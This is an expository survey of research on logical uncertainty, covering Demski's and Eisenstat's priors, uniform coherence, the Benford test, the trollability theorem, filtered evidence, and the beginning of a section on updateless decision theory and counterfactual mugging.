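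To do well on such sequences, Garrabrant, Demski and Benja Fallenstein modified Demski's procedure so that it draws programs in place of sentences. The 2016 paper gives this version for time *t*:

1. Start with the first *t* axioms of arithmetic.
2. Toss coins to write 2<sup>*t*</sup> strings of 2<sup>*t*</sup> bits each. Run each string as a program for 2<sup>*t*</sup> steps, and read what it prints as a list of sentences.
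3. Take the lists in order. For each one, check all proofs up to length 2<sup>*t*</sup> for a contradiction with the sentences kept so far. If there is none, keep the whole list. Otherwise discard the whole list.
4. Output, as the credence in each sentence, the probability over all possible coin tosses that the sentence is among those kept.

At *t* = 3 this means eight programs of eight bits each, so there are 2<sup>64</sup> possible results of the coin tosses to average over. At *t* = 10 there are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup>. As *t* grows, the credences converge to those of an ideal procedure that runs its programs forever and detects every contradiction. The ideal procedure is coherent, and it gives every sentence consistent with the axioms a credence of at least 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, where *k* is the length of a program that prints only that sentence. It therefore never rules out an outcome, good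 or bad, that the axioms leave open.

When the procedure draws programs, a single draw can add an endless list of sentences. Suppose a 20-bit program T prints such a list. Each draw has about a one in a million chance of producing T, and if the procedure keeps T, it keeps the entire list. The original procedure would have to collect the sentences separately. If they are logically independent and each is as likely to come up as its own negation, the chance that a run keeps the first 100 is 2<sup>−100</sup>, and the chance that it keeps all of them is zero.

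In a suitable language, the original procedure could get around this by drawing the single sentence "everything T prints is true". But it could draw "T prints something false" first, and it would then have to reject "everything T prints is true". This can happen even when T prints only theorems. The usual axioms of arithmetic hold for the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also in structures with extra *nonstandard* numbers larger than all of these. In such a structure T might print a falsehood at a nonstandard step, although it never does at an ordinary one. "T prints something false" is therefore consistent, and there is always some chance that it is drawn first. With programs, an earlier list can block T only by contradicting some finite number of sentences that T really prints. If those are theorems, no consistent list can contradict them, so a run that has already kept "T prints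 something false" can still keep every sentence on T's list.

### Uniform coherence

Garrabrant wanted a requirement like coherence that would apply to a method's answers on the way to the limit. His definition in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* is called *uniform coherence*. Write P<sub>*t*</sub>(A) for the credence in A at time *t*, and let A<sub>1</sub>, A<sub>2</sub>, A<sub>3</sub> and so on be a sequence of sentences that some program prints, and likewise for B and C. The method is uniformly coherent if three things hold for all such sequences:

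- The credence in a fixed contradiction, such as 0 = 1, tends to 0.
- If each A<sub>*t*</sub> provably implies A<sub>*t*+1</sub>, then P<sub>*t*</sub>(A<sub>*t*</sub>) converges to some limit.
- If exactly one of A<sub>*t*</sub>, B<sub>*t*</sub> and C<sub>*t*</sub> is provably true for each *t*, then P<sub>*t*</sub>(A<sub>*t*</sub>) + P<sub>*t*</sub>(B<sub>*t*</sub>) + P<sub>*t*</sub>(C<sub>*t*</sub>) tends to 1.

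In this version the program may take any amount of time to print each sentence, and A<sub>*t*</sub> is the latest sentence it has finished printing by time *t*. The 2016 paper renamed the property *inductive coherence* and required the program to print its *t*-th sentence within a time polynomial in *t*.

Most of the consequences come from the third condition. If B<sub>*t*</sub> and C<sub>*t*</sub> are both the contradiction 0 = 1, the credences in any printable sequence of theorems must tend to 1. This must hold even if the shortest proofs grow so fast that the method could not have found them yet. If A<sub>*t*</sub> is "the 10<sup>*t*</sup>-th digit of pi is even", B<sub>*t*</sub> is "the 10<sup>*t*</sup>-th digit of pi is odd" and C<sub>*t*</sub> is 0 = 1, the credences in even and odd must come to sum to 1, although the method never has time to compute the digit. Ordinary coherence in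 the limit also follows, because a program may print the same sentence over and over.

Garrabrant first posed the open question of whether a uniformly coherent method exists. The modified Demski prior is one. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* credits the proof mainly to Fallenstein. The proof that the prior meets the third condition goes roughly as follows.

1. Write a program that prints "exactly one of A<sub>1</sub>, B<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>1</sub> is true", then the same for A<sub>2</sub>, B<sub>2</sub> and C<sub>2</sub>, and so on. Every line is a theorem.
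2. This program has a fixed length, so the growing number of draws will almost certainly include it. If it is 100 bits long, the chance of missing it is about 37 percent at *t* = 100 but only about 3 in 10,000 at *t* = 103.
3. The procedure will almost certainly keep it, too. A list of theorems can clash only with lists that were already inconsistent with the axioms, and given enough time the check will have thrown those out.
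4. The draws will also include short programs that print only A<sub>*t*</sub>, or only "not A<sub>*t*</sub>", and likewise for B and C. Such a program needs to specify little more than the number *t*, so 2<sup>*t*</sup> draws are plenty. The consistency check is designed so that the procedure keeps exactly one sentence from each such pair.
5. Nearly every run therefore contains "exactly one of the three is true" and a verdict on each of them. The check catches simple contradictions, so exactly one verdict is positive. Averaged over all runs, the three credences sum to nearly 1.

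For the second condition, if each sentence implies the next, a complete theory can switch from "false" to "true" at most once along the sequence. For each possible switching point there is a program that prints the matching pattern of denials and assertions, and one more program prints only denials. The procedure eventually accepts A<sub>*t*</sub> in runs where the switch comes at some finite point, and eventually rejects it in runs where the switch never comes. The credence is an average over these cases, so it converges. The original prior might also be uniformly coherent, but this proof doesn't show it, because a run of the original procedure can begin with the denial of the pattern in step 1.

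Outside readers were less impressed. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy collected assessments of work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Garrabrant worked, in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One external reviewer noted that the running time is double-exponential and asked what assurance a person has if she must decide early, using a small *t*. The reviewer suspected that no general method could tell how far a credence still was from its limit. That is correct, because a reliable bound on the error would reveal which sentences are provable. The same argument shows that Demski's prior is uncomputable. An internal reviewer noted that a uniformly coherent method may assign certainty to something it has not proved, provided that it corrects itself later. This is a serious limitation for a cautious agent,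 because uniform coherence guarantees nothing about the credences when she has to act.

### Getting the frequencies right

Uniform coherence also does not determine what the credences should be. Credences of 0.9 in "even" and 0.1 in "odd" for every distant digit of pi would correctly sum to 1, but hardly anyone would call them reasonable.

Participants at a MIRI workshop in December 2013 had already found a problem of this kind in Demski's original prior. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, credits it to Paul Christiano. Suppose a reasoner learns that exactly 90 percent of 10<sup>100</sup> logically unrelated claims, F(1), F(2), ..., are true. She ought to give each one a credence of about 0.9. Demski's procedure in effect decides each claim by a fair coin toss when it comes up. After about 2 × 10<sup>99</sup> tosses, it has marked 10 percent of the claims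 false and must accept all the rest. Claims with short descriptions tend to come up first, so F(1) gets a credence of about 0.5, which makes it five times as likely to be false as the evidence suggests. Conditioning on the 90 percent figure does not help, because in almost all the runs where that figure is true, the procedure drew it early as a sentence of its own and then started tossing coins.

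*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) builds a test around a cleaner case, the first digits of some enormous powers of 3. The powers of 3, like many collections of numbers, follow *Benford's law*, which gives the frequency of a leading digit *d* as log<sub>10</sub>(1 + 1/*d*), or about 30.1 percent for 1 and 4.6 percent for 9. In the paper's arrow notation, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3<sup>27</sup>, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. Probably nobody will ever know the first digit of 3↑↑↑3. A method passes the *Benford test* if its credence that the number with *n* arrows begins with 1 tends to log<sub>10</sub>2, about 0.30103, as *n* grows, while the method runs within a time limit much too short to find the digit.

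An earlier version in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* used Ackermann numbers, another fast-growing sequence. When *n* is a power of 10, the *n*-th Ackermann number is too, so its first digit is 1. A good method had to give a credence of 1 that the first digit is 1 in these cases, and 0.301 in the rest.

Anyone can pass such a test by writing 0.30103 into the program, so the paper also defines a general one. Call a set of provable or refutable sentences an *irreducible pattern* with probability *p* if no fast program can pick out a subset in which the frequency of true sentences differs from *p* by more than chance would explain. More exactly, there must be a constant *c* such that for every program W, *K* bits long, that quickly picks out *m* or more of the sentences, the fraction *r* of true ones among the first *m* it picks satisfies

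|*r* − *p*| < *cK*√(log log *m*) / √*m*.

The right-hand side shrinks as *m* grows, but just slowly enough that independent tosses of a biased coin would stay within it. The bound is looser for longer programs because there are more of them, and some will pick out an unusual-looking subset by chance. A method passes the general test if its credences tend to *p* on every irreducible pattern.

The paper's algorithm does this by looking for a good reference class. For a given sentence, it considers short programs that pick out a class containing that sentence, and checks how often the members it has settled were true. It then looks for sub-classes with a different frequency, which would show that the class was too broad. It gives each candidate probability a penalty, which is larger if the class takes many bits to describe or if the observed frequency in a sub-class is far from the candidate.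 The penalty for a mismatch grows roughly with the square root of the number of settled cases, so a hundred times as much evidence makes the penalty for the same mismatch about ten times as large. The algorithm scores each candidate using the sub-class that gives it the largest penalty, and outputs the candidate with the lowest score.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that this algorithm passes the general test. It also passes the Benford test itself if the leading digits in question follow Benford's law and no fast program can predict them any better. They consider both conditions likely but did not prove them. *Optimal predictor schemes pass a Benford test* proves that a different method passes its own version of the general test. No one has proved whether either version of Demski's prior passes. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues say that they have no reason to expect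 their method to find the right frequencies. The reference-class algorithm has the opposite shortcoming, since its designers did not try to make it satisfy the probability axioms, even in the limit.

The failure of an earlier approach shows one reason the two goals conflict. That approach was modelled on Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that averages over all programs, gives shorter ones more weight and discards those that make a wrong prediction. Garrabrant (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, constructed a sequence on which the approach fails. In simplified form, X and Y are bits that take a long time to compute, and to a fast predictor each looks like a coin that lands on 1 a third of the time. Y takes far longer to compute than X. A program must first predict Z, which is 1 if exactly one of X and Y is 1. The right credence that Z is 1 is 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3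 × 1/3 = 4/9. By the time the program must predict Y, it can compute X but still does not know whether its prediction for Z was correct.

The right credence that Y is 1 is still 1/3. But X and the old guess about Z together imply a value for Y, so a program that predicts the other value must have made a mistake somewhere. A program that sticks to its guess about Z gets both predictions right about 51 percent of the time, compared with about 28 percent for one that makes a fresh guess about Y. Over many such rounds, the programs that stick to their old guesses come to dominate, and the method's credence that Y is 1 switches between 4/9 and 5/9. Garrabrant argues that the guess about Z came from ignorance of X and should not influence the prediction for Y. Rewarding a reasoner for consistency with her early guesses clearly makes her later beliefs worse in this case.

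According to MIRI's 2016 *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, inductive coherence captured logical relations between claims, and an algorithm for predicting the results of long computations captured frequencies, but the methods for one did not seem to help with the other. Later that year, Garrabrant induction captured both by letting fast programs bet against its credences. A program that notices a broken logical relation or a wrong frequency can profit until the credences correct the mistake. Another line of work kept a coherent prior and chose it for its worst-case score over all complete theories, which brings it closer to worst-case pessimism.

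### Programs that rarely guess

Demski thought he had found a specific reason why the modified prior would get frequencies wrong. In *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior*, he considers a coin that lands "true" 30 percent of the time. He adds a predicate S to the language of arithmetic, where S(*n*) means that toss *n* landed "true". He then asks what probability the prior will give to "true" on the next toss after being conditioned on many earlier ones.

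Some programs print a guess about every toss. Suppose that together they guess "true" at the correct rate of 30 percent. After 100 tosses, 30 of them true, the share of these programs that has made no mistakes is 0.3<sup>30</sup> × 0.7<sup>70</sup>, or about 3 in 10<sup>27</sup>. A program that prints nothing about the first 100 tosses and starts guessing at toss 101 cannot be contradicted by any outcome so far. Its only disadvantage is the extra length needed to specify the number 101, which with a simple code reduces its weight by a factor of about 10,000. At toss 101 such programs far outweigh the ones with a perfect record, although their guesses are untested. At toss 102 another set of untested programs dominates, so the prior's predictions never converge to the 30 percent rate. Demski presented this argument as a sketch with a gap, because he could not rule out that programs guessing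 on some of the earlier tosses would correct the prediction.

He withdrew the original form of the argument in *Modified Demski Prior Problem*. The argument works if the reasoner adds each observed toss to the axioms, but fails if she conditions on the tosses. When she adds them as axioms, a program that outputs nothing about a toss is consistent with either result. Conditioning instead removes every complete theory that gets an observed toss wrong, and a complete theory must include a result for every toss. If the first program drawn outputs nothing about tosses 1 to 100, later programs must supply those results, and the chance that all 100 are right is about as small as before, so a program gains no advantage by leaving tosses out.

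Conditioning thus lets the modified prior learn the rate of a real coin. In *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior*, Demski strengthened the case by comparing the modified prior with the *universal semimeasure*, the weighting of sequences behind Solomonoff induction. He argued that the semimeasure's probability for any finite sequence is at most a fixed constant times the modified prior's, because one program can simulate the machine behind the semimeasure and print its output as claims about S. The constant limits how much extra evidence the modified prior could need to reach the same conclusion as the semimeasure.

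The comparison does not hold in reverse. A program can print, for each sentence of arithmetic, that S holds of the sentence's code number exactly when the sentence is true. Demski's prior therefore gives positive probability to the possibility that the observed sequence spells out a complete, consistent extension of arithmetic. By a result of Antonín Kučera, no program fed random bits has a positive chance of producing such a sequence, so the semimeasure gives that possibility probability zero. Demski thought his definition of dominance was stricter than the textbook one. A commenter proved that the two are equivalent for probability distributions, and added that the comparison with a semimeasure depends on how one extends the semimeasure to infinite sequences, which Demski had not specified.

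The case that matters for computational uncertainty remains open. The digits of pi follow from the axioms, and the modified procedure puts the axioms in before it draws any programs. When it computes another digit, it discards the programs that output the wrong digit and leaves untouched those that output nothing about it, as in the version of the argument that works. Demski therefore conjectured that natural approximations of the modified prior fail to learn frequencies in mathematics, even in the easy setting where there is time to compute every earlier answer before guessing the next.

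Demski also conjectured a remedy: start with a prior that is uncertain even about the axioms of arithmetic, and condition on each result as the reasoner proves it. Computer scientists know the difficulty as the *sleeping experts* problem, in which a forecaster must combine advisers who may abstain. Conditioning solves it by in effect scoring an adviser who abstains as if it had matched the average performance of the others on the questions it skipped. Demski stated both conjectures informally and proved neither.

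## 2016 to 2020: whether a Bayesian can learn from proofs without being misled

Demski conjectured that treating theorems as evidence would fix the modified prior. Methods that do this, which can be called *Bayesian logical induction*, start with a computable prior and condition on each sentence as it is proved. Garrabrant induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues set out in *Logical Induction*, works differently. Its credences are prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day, programs called traders buy and sell shares, and those that have made money have more influence on later prices. The prices must meet one condition, which is that no *efficient* trader, meaning one that runs in polynomial time, can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The credences therefore change through trading rather than conditioning.

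Demski had reason to prefer that an agent condition on proofs, because its earlier self would have wanted to replace any other rule for changing its credences. He therefore asked whether the credences of a computable Bayesian who learns from proofs will at least converge as the proofs accumulate. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), he proved that they may not.

### How true theorems can mislead

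The theorem has several versions. The simplest, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, applies to any reasoner who meets four conditions:

- A program can calculate her credences.
- Her credences obey the probability axioms as far as "and", "or" and "not" are concerned. She need not recognise every theorem of arithmetic.
- She gives no theorem of arithmetic a credence of zero.
- When someone shows her a theorem, she conditions on that theorem.

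Whenever the reasoner gives a sentence a credence strictly between 0 and 1, a teacher can push that credence as close to 0 or 1 as he likes by showing her only theorems. Demski calls such a reasoner *trollable*, after the internet troll.

The teacher first needs a theorem B that she considers no more than 50 percent likely if A is true. Such a theorem must exist. If P(B given A) were above 1/2 for every theorem B, every refutable sentence would get less than 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program that calculated these probabilities could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by checking whether each was above or below 1/2. No program can do that, even if it is allowed to give any answer for sentences that are neither.

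The teacher then shows her "A implies B". This is a theorem, because B is. Here is one round, for a reasoner who starts with a credence of 0.5 in A:

| | Before | After learning "A implies B" |
|---|---|---|
| A true, B true | 0.20 | 0.286 |
| A true, B false | 0.30 | 0 |
| A false, B true | 0.25 | 0.357 |
| A false, B false | 0.25 | 0.357 |
| Credence in A | 0.50 | 0.286 |

The implication rules out only the second row, and all of that row's credence counted toward A. Each such round multiplies the odds on A by P(B given A), which here is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Since the teacher can always find a B for which this probability is 1/2 or less, he can at least halve the odds every time. To raise her credence, he looks for a theorem C that she considers no more than 50 percent likely if A is false, and shows her "not A implies C". If each round exactly halves or doubles the odds, ten halvings reduce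 even odds to 1 to 1,024, and twenty doublings then raise them to 1,024 to 1.

She breaks no Bayesian rule along the way. Before the round in the table, she gave "A implies B" a credence of 0.7. If it had turned out false, she would have become certain of A. Her expected credence in A was therefore 0.7 × 0.286 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5, as the expected-credence rule requires. But the teacher knew that the implication could not turn out false. He also knew B and did not tell her. If he had shown her B, her credence in A would have fallen only to 0.20/0.45, or 0.444, so most of the drop came from his choice to report the weaker of the two facts.

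Demski compares this to the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. The proof uses the axiom of choice, and someone who learns of it may reasonably become less confident in that axiom. That strange result depends on the axiom, whereas the teacher's B is true whether or not A is, though the reasoner cannot tell that it is.

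### Why the swings never end

After any finite number of rounds, the reasoner's credences still meet all four conditions, so the teacher can find another suitable theorem. Only settling A could stop him, and some sentences are never settled. Demski shows this for a slightly different reasoner, who conditions on "B is provable" instead of B and accepts that whatever is provable is true. If she eventually ruled out, for every sentence, either that it was provable or that it was refutable, a program could wait for her to do so and thereby separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which, again, no program can do.

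So the open sentences never run out. In the *n*-th stage, the teacher takes the first *n* of them, halves the odds on each one *n* times, and then doubles them *n* times. Some credences swing ever closer to both 0 and 1 and never converge.

The teacher can make a reasoner waver over sentences that someone will eventually prove, as well as over those that nobody can ever prove or refute. Until the proof is found, her credence in such a sentence can be arbitrarily wrong, and a cautious agent often has to act during that period. The problem doesn't require a malicious teacher. Demski worried more that a reasoner's own theorem prover might find proofs in a misleading order. If so, a person who distrusts her early beliefs and waits for more theorems cannot count on her beliefs improving while she waits.

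### Predicting the teacher

An obvious defence is to predict which theorems the teacher will show. If the reasoner is already almost certain that he will show her "A implies B", seeing it should barely change her beliefs. In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* (May 2016), Demski sketches an argument that this defence fails, even against a teacher who makes no effort to choose his theorems well.

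This teacher runs through all the theorems of arithmetic, B<sub>1</sub>, B<sub>2</sub>, B<sub>3</sub> and so on, and shows her "A implies B<sub>*n*</sub>" for each. Each step multiplies the odds on A by the probability she gives the new implication, assuming A is true. Good predictions bring these factors close to 1, but the factors must approach 1 quickly enough to keep the odds from going to zero. If the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, their product never falls below 1/2. If they are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, they also approach 1, but their product goes to zero, and so do the odds on A.

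The product of all the factors is also her initial probability, given A, that all the implications are true. If the product were above zero, she would be giving a positive probability to A together with all the theorems of arithmetic. Her computable prior would then have a positive chance of picking out a complete, consistent extension of arithmetic, which Kučera's result rules out. The product must therefore be zero, even if she has far more computing power than the teacher and he follows a simple, predictable routine.

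An implication can't mislead the reasoner if she has already proved its conclusion, because she learns nothing new from it. This helps if she works faster than the teacher and does not let him influence what she tries to prove next. But then the order of her own proofs can mislead her. Demski concluded that a reasoner who conditions on proofs in this way must have an uncomputable prior, have incoherent credences, or be so weak at prediction that she never becomes nearly certain of a consistent pattern.

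### Eisenstat's prior

During a discussion at MIRI, someone suggested that the trouble came from ignoring the source of the information. Suppose a person sees 20 balls from a ball pit, all red. She should conclude that most of the balls in the pit are red if these were picked at random, but not if someone was choosing red ones to show her. Likewise, a reasoner who understood how the teacher chose his theorems could discount them. In 2016 Demski did not know how to model this. The mathematician Sam Eisenstat found a way, which Demski published in January 2018 as *An Untrollable Mathematician*.

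Eisenstat used the procedure of Demski's original prior but weakened its consistency check. A newly drawn sentence now only has to be *propositionally consistent* with those already kept, which means that no contradiction follows from the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone. The procedure draws from a fixed distribution μ, which gives every sentence a positive weight, and the kept sentences are labelled S<sub>1</sub>, S<sub>2</sub>, S<sub>3</sub> and so on. The credence in a sentence A is still the chance that A appears in this sequence.

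His new idea was to treat the sequence as a model of the order in which facts are revealed. When someone proves the *n*-th theorem, the reasoner conditions on "S<sub>*n*</sub> is this theorem". She therefore takes into account both that the theorem is true and that it was the *n*-th to be revealed.

The weaker check makes the prior computable. Truth tables can always show whether a finite list is propositionally consistent, and at every step at least one of A and "not A" can still be drawn. If each has a weight of at least 0.01, the chance that neither has been drawn after 1,000 draws is less than 1 in 20,000. A program can therefore calculate the credence in A to any required accuracy by going through the possible sequences up to a known length.

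#### The floor

Suppose the theorems announced so far leave both A and "not A" propositionally possible. The chance that the next draw is A is at least μ(A), since throwing out inconsistent sentences can only increase the share of the others. Her credence in A is the chance that A is ever drawn, so it is also at least μ(A). The same reasoning applied to "not A" shows that her credence in A is at most 1 − μ(not A). Her credence stays within these limits whatever order the theorems arrive in, as long as both A and "not A" remain possible.

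Suppose, for example, that A and "not A" have a weight of 0.02 each, and that at first no other sentence bears on A. Her credence in A is then 0.5. The teacher shows her "A implies B<sub>1</sub>", "A implies B<sub>2</sub>" and so on, so that drawing "not B<sub>1</sub>", "not B<sub>2</sub>" or any of the rest would now rule A out. If these negations have a total weight of 0.06, the draws that could settle A have a total weight of at most 0.10. A has 0.02 of that, so her credence in it is still at least 0.2. The teacher can add more implications, but the weights of all sentences sum to 1. Even if his sentences took up the remaining 0.96, her credence would not fall below 0.02.

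#### Convergence

The floor and ceiling alone would let her credence swing between them forever. Eisenstat's argument also rules this out, and a reader's comment under the post gives a particularly clear version of the proof.

1. Suppose A has a weight of 0.01. Choose a finite set of sentences that includes A and leaves out less than 0.0001 of the total weight.
2. If sentences keep being drawn from μ, the chance that A comes up before any sentence outside the set is at least 0.01/0.0101, or about 99 percent. By the time A comes up, its truth is settled, because the procedure either keeps it or has already kept something that rules it out.
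3. There are only finitely many ways to make the sentences in the set true or false. With 20 sentences there are about a million. A theorem can eliminate some of these combinations, but none ever comes back, so at some point the theorems stop eliminating them.
4. From then on, a new theorem can affect A only through sentences outside the set. It can therefore change her credence in A by at most about one percentage point.

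The same argument works for any smaller margin, so her credence in A converges even if nobody ever proves or refutes it. The limit depends only on which theorems nature eventually announces, not on their order. If nature announces every theorem of arithmetic, her credences converge to a fully coherent distribution over the complete extensions of arithmetic.

#### The condition it escapes

Eisenstat's reasoner is computable, obeys the propositional axioms, rules out no theorem and updates by conditioning. The trolling theorem does not apply to her because its fourth condition requires her to condition on each new theorem itself, whereas she conditions on nature announcing it as the *n*-th theorem. In the trolling argument, "A implies B" counts against A because it must be true if A is false. But A being false does not guarantee that nature will announce "A implies B" as the *n*-th theorem.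 Conditioning on "B is provable" did not help in 2016 because it still did not account for why this theorem had come up and not another.

The drawback of this protection is that the reasoner's model of her source is crude, and she never revises it. After a thousand theorems that all begin "A implies", she still expects the next one to come from μ like any other. In terms of Demski's three options, she is weak at prediction. She also expects every sentence to be decided eventually, although arithmetic leaves some undecided.

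The floor can also be very low. At most 50 sentences can have a weight of 0.02 or more, so for nearly all the rest a teacher may still be able to cause large swings in her credence before it converges. She cannot learn from the convergence proof when that will happen, so she may have good reason to distrust her credence in an obscure sentence even though she can be sure it will settle.

### Drawing constraints in place of sentences

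The modified Demski prior improved on the original by sampling programs that print lists of sentences. Alex Appel tried to change Eisenstat's prior in the same way in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (February 2018).

A direct copy would not work, because a program that prints sentences might print A after a minute, after a million years or never. Nobody would know how long to wait before either A or "not A" had almost certainly appeared, so nobody could calculate the credence in A to a chosen accuracy within a known time. Appel therefore used programs that read a list of sentences and accept or reject it within a time limit. Each program constrains which sentences can be announced. Propositional consistency is one such constraint, and Eisenstat's prior is the special case in which it is the only one.

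The procedure repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a program at random. Add it to the pool if it answers on time and accepts the list of sentences so far at every stage of its growth.
2. Draw a sentence A. Ask each program in the pool whether the list could continue with A, and whether it could continue with "not A". Permanently remove any program that runs out of time or rejects both.
3. Compare the total weight of the programs that accept only A with that of the programs that accept only "not A". Ignore those that accept both.
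4. Add A or "not A" to the list, with probabilities in proportion to those two weights, and permanently remove the programs on the losing side.

If the programs that accept only A have weight 0.03 and those that accept only "not A" have weight 0.01, the procedure adds A with probability 3/4. Appel considered a fair coin toss for step 4. But with enough computing power, a search will always find programs that fit every past theorem and disagree about the next one, so a coin toss would get half of these cases wrong forever.

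The aim is to let a reasoner learn which sources to trust. Suppose a powerful computer M keeps announcing results, and all those the reasoner has been able to check are true. One constraint rejects any list that contains both "M announced A" and "not A". As evidence for this constraint accumulates, she should become nearly certain of A when M announces it, even if she is far from able to prove it herself. She does not need to assign a positive probability to M's entire infinite output being true, since she does not yet know what that output will be.

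Appel's argument that the true constraints win relies on counting mistakes. Suppose a true constraint has a weight of 2<sup>−20</sup>, or about one in a million. As the reasoner conditions on real theorems, the procedure removes each program the first time it is wrong. All the programs together have a weight of at most 1, so the programs that are wrong at a given step can have more than one percent of the true constraint's weight at no more than about 105 million steps. After those steps, the true constraint far outweighs any programs that disagree with it. The bound is finite, but it offers little reassurance to someone who has to act soon.

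The post states this and its other main claims informally and fully proves none of them. Appel expected that a program could approximate the prior in a known time and that a reasoner could condition it on sentences or constraints. He also expected the reasoner to learn every true constraint that a program can check within the time limit. He hoped to avoid a complete check for propositional consistency. Eisenstat's reasoner is certain of every tautology, however long, whereas a weaker check would let a reasoner be uncertain about a formula that would take years to evaluate.

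He soon found a problem with that last idea. A quick check might reject a list only if it contains both a set of premises and a sentence they directly contradict, such as A, "A implies not C" and C. Suppose the list already contains A, B, "A implies C" and "B implies not C". This list passes, because it contains neither C nor "not C". When the procedure draws C, the check rejects adding either C or "not C", so the procedure removes C. A reasoner who uses this prior would therefore come to expect a basic rule of logic to stop applying at some point. Appel considered letting the procedure halt in such cases and rescaling the probabilities of A and "not A" to sum to 1, but did not publish a finished solution.

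### What Garrabrant induction still does better

After Eisenstat's result, Demski still thought the best treatment of logical uncertainty was Garrabrant induction. Its credences also converge whatever order the proofs come in, and it has many more proven strengths. The most relevant one for an unfinished computation is that it learns frequencies.

Let D<sub>*n*</sub> be the claim that the *n*-th digit of pi is not 9. If the digits look random to every fast program, Garrabrant induction's credences in these claims converge to the right frequency, about 0.9. Nobody has proved that the same holds for Eisenstat's prior, and the prior's construction suggests that it does not. Announcing a million earlier results does not change the weights of D<sub>*n*</sub> and "not D<sub>*n*</sub>" for the next digit. If those weights are equal, the credence of a Bayesian with this prior should stay close to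 0.5, apart from the effect of any longer sentences that link the digits.

Appel's constraints do not clearly solve this. "About 90 percent of the digits are not 9" does not forbid any particular next digit, so no program that only accepts or rejects lists can express it fully. The weights of competing programs might still reproduce the frequency, but Appel did not settle how his method would interact with the prediction of sequences. He saw a conflict between the two, because his method needs A or "not A" to turn up by a known time, while a good predictor may have excellent reason to think that neither will for an astronomically long time.

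### Selectively reported evidence

In March 2020, Demski argued that a natural improvement to Eisenstat's prior cannot work in general. The improvement would replace the fixed μ with a richer set of hypotheses about how nature, or a teacher, chooses what to announce. He framed the argument in terms of *filtered evidence*, meaning true reports that someone has selected. The standard Bayesian advice for such evidence is to condition on "the speaker said A" and not simply on A, which requires a model of the speaker.

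Demski's listener would ideally have four properties:

- She gives a positive probability to every hypothesis on which the speaker is reading out the output of some program, or at least of some fast program.
- She believes that the speaker is honest, so her credence in A, given that the speaker claims A at some time, is 1.
- Her credences are consistent, at least in the sense that those in A and "not A" never sum to more than 1.
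- A program can calculate her credences.

No listener can have all four. Suppose the speaker is reading out the theorems of arithmetic from a program that will eventually print them all. The listener starts with a credence of one in a million that he is using this program. If her other hypotheses on average give each of his claims a probability of 1/2, her credence that he is using it rises to about 0.51 after 20 claims. If she learned more slowly, she would still reach this credence, but after more claims.

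For each theorem, she now gives a probability above 1/2 that the speaker will eventually claim it. Since she considers him honest, her credence in every theorem must also be above 1/2, and by consistency her credence in every refutable sentence must be below 1/2. A program that calculated her credences would then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is the same impossible task as in the trolling theorem.

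The speaker has told no lies and need not have tried to mislead anyone. The contradiction arises because the listener has found the correct explanation of what he is doing. One could object that his honesty is a side issue and that the real mistake is to expect her to know immediately everything a program will ever print. Demski replied that in Bayesian theory, if a hypothesis implies that the speaker will claim A, the probability of that claim given the hypothesis is already 1, whether or not she has worked it out. Her hypotheses about the speaker therefore bring back the assumption of logical omniscience, even if she began with no opinion about arithmetic.

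Demski agreed that, for readers who knew the earlier research, the argument was best understood as a negative result about extending Eisenstat's prior to learn richer patterns. Eisenstat's reasoner avoids the contradiction by giving up the first property, since she never considers the hypothesis that nature is reading from a particular program. Garrabrant induction instead gives up consistency at any finite time and requires it only in the limit.

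*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a reply from November 2023, describes two camps of news sources that each select true reports to support their own side. Each camp contains some reliable sources and some unreliable ones. A reader persuaded by one camp will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable. This makes it hard to judge the sources separately from the dispute, but the difficulty concerns ordinary facts and adds nothing to the theory of learning from proofs.

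Work on Bayesian logical induction seems to have stopped with Demski's argument from 2020. In March 2026, that was still the most recent post listed as linking to *An Untrollable Mathematician*, and no completed version of Appel's prior appears to have followed.

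## 2009 to 2018: updateless decision theory makes agents act on early beliefs

A reasoner with poor first guesses about mathematics can usually correct them before they do much harm, because she computes more and acts on what she learns. *Updateless decision theory* (UDT) removes this safeguard. An agent who follows it uses her initial beliefs to choose a plan that covers every situation she might face, and keeps to that plan whatever she learns later. The argument for doing so comes from a puzzle about a coin toss.

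### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov imagined a being called Omega that never lies and can predict what anyone would do. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts she would have paid on tails. The agent knows nothing of this until Omega appears, explains the rules and tells her the coin landed tails.

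| Policy | Tails | Heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent who conditions on the coin landing tails gives heads a probability of zero, so only the tails column matters to her. Paying loses $100 there, so she refuses. Before the toss, she would have wanted to bind herself to pay. Nesov describes how she could have done this by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she ever refused Omega, which would have made refusing cost more than paying. But she heard about the game too late to do so.

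LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that the two most common decision theories both have this problem. Causal decision theory judges an act by its effects, and evidential decision theory judges it by what it is evidence for. An agent using either theory would agree to Omega's deal before the toss but refuse when the time comes. She therefore has a reason to rewrite her own decision procedure before the toss, and such rewriting is risky for an artificial agent.

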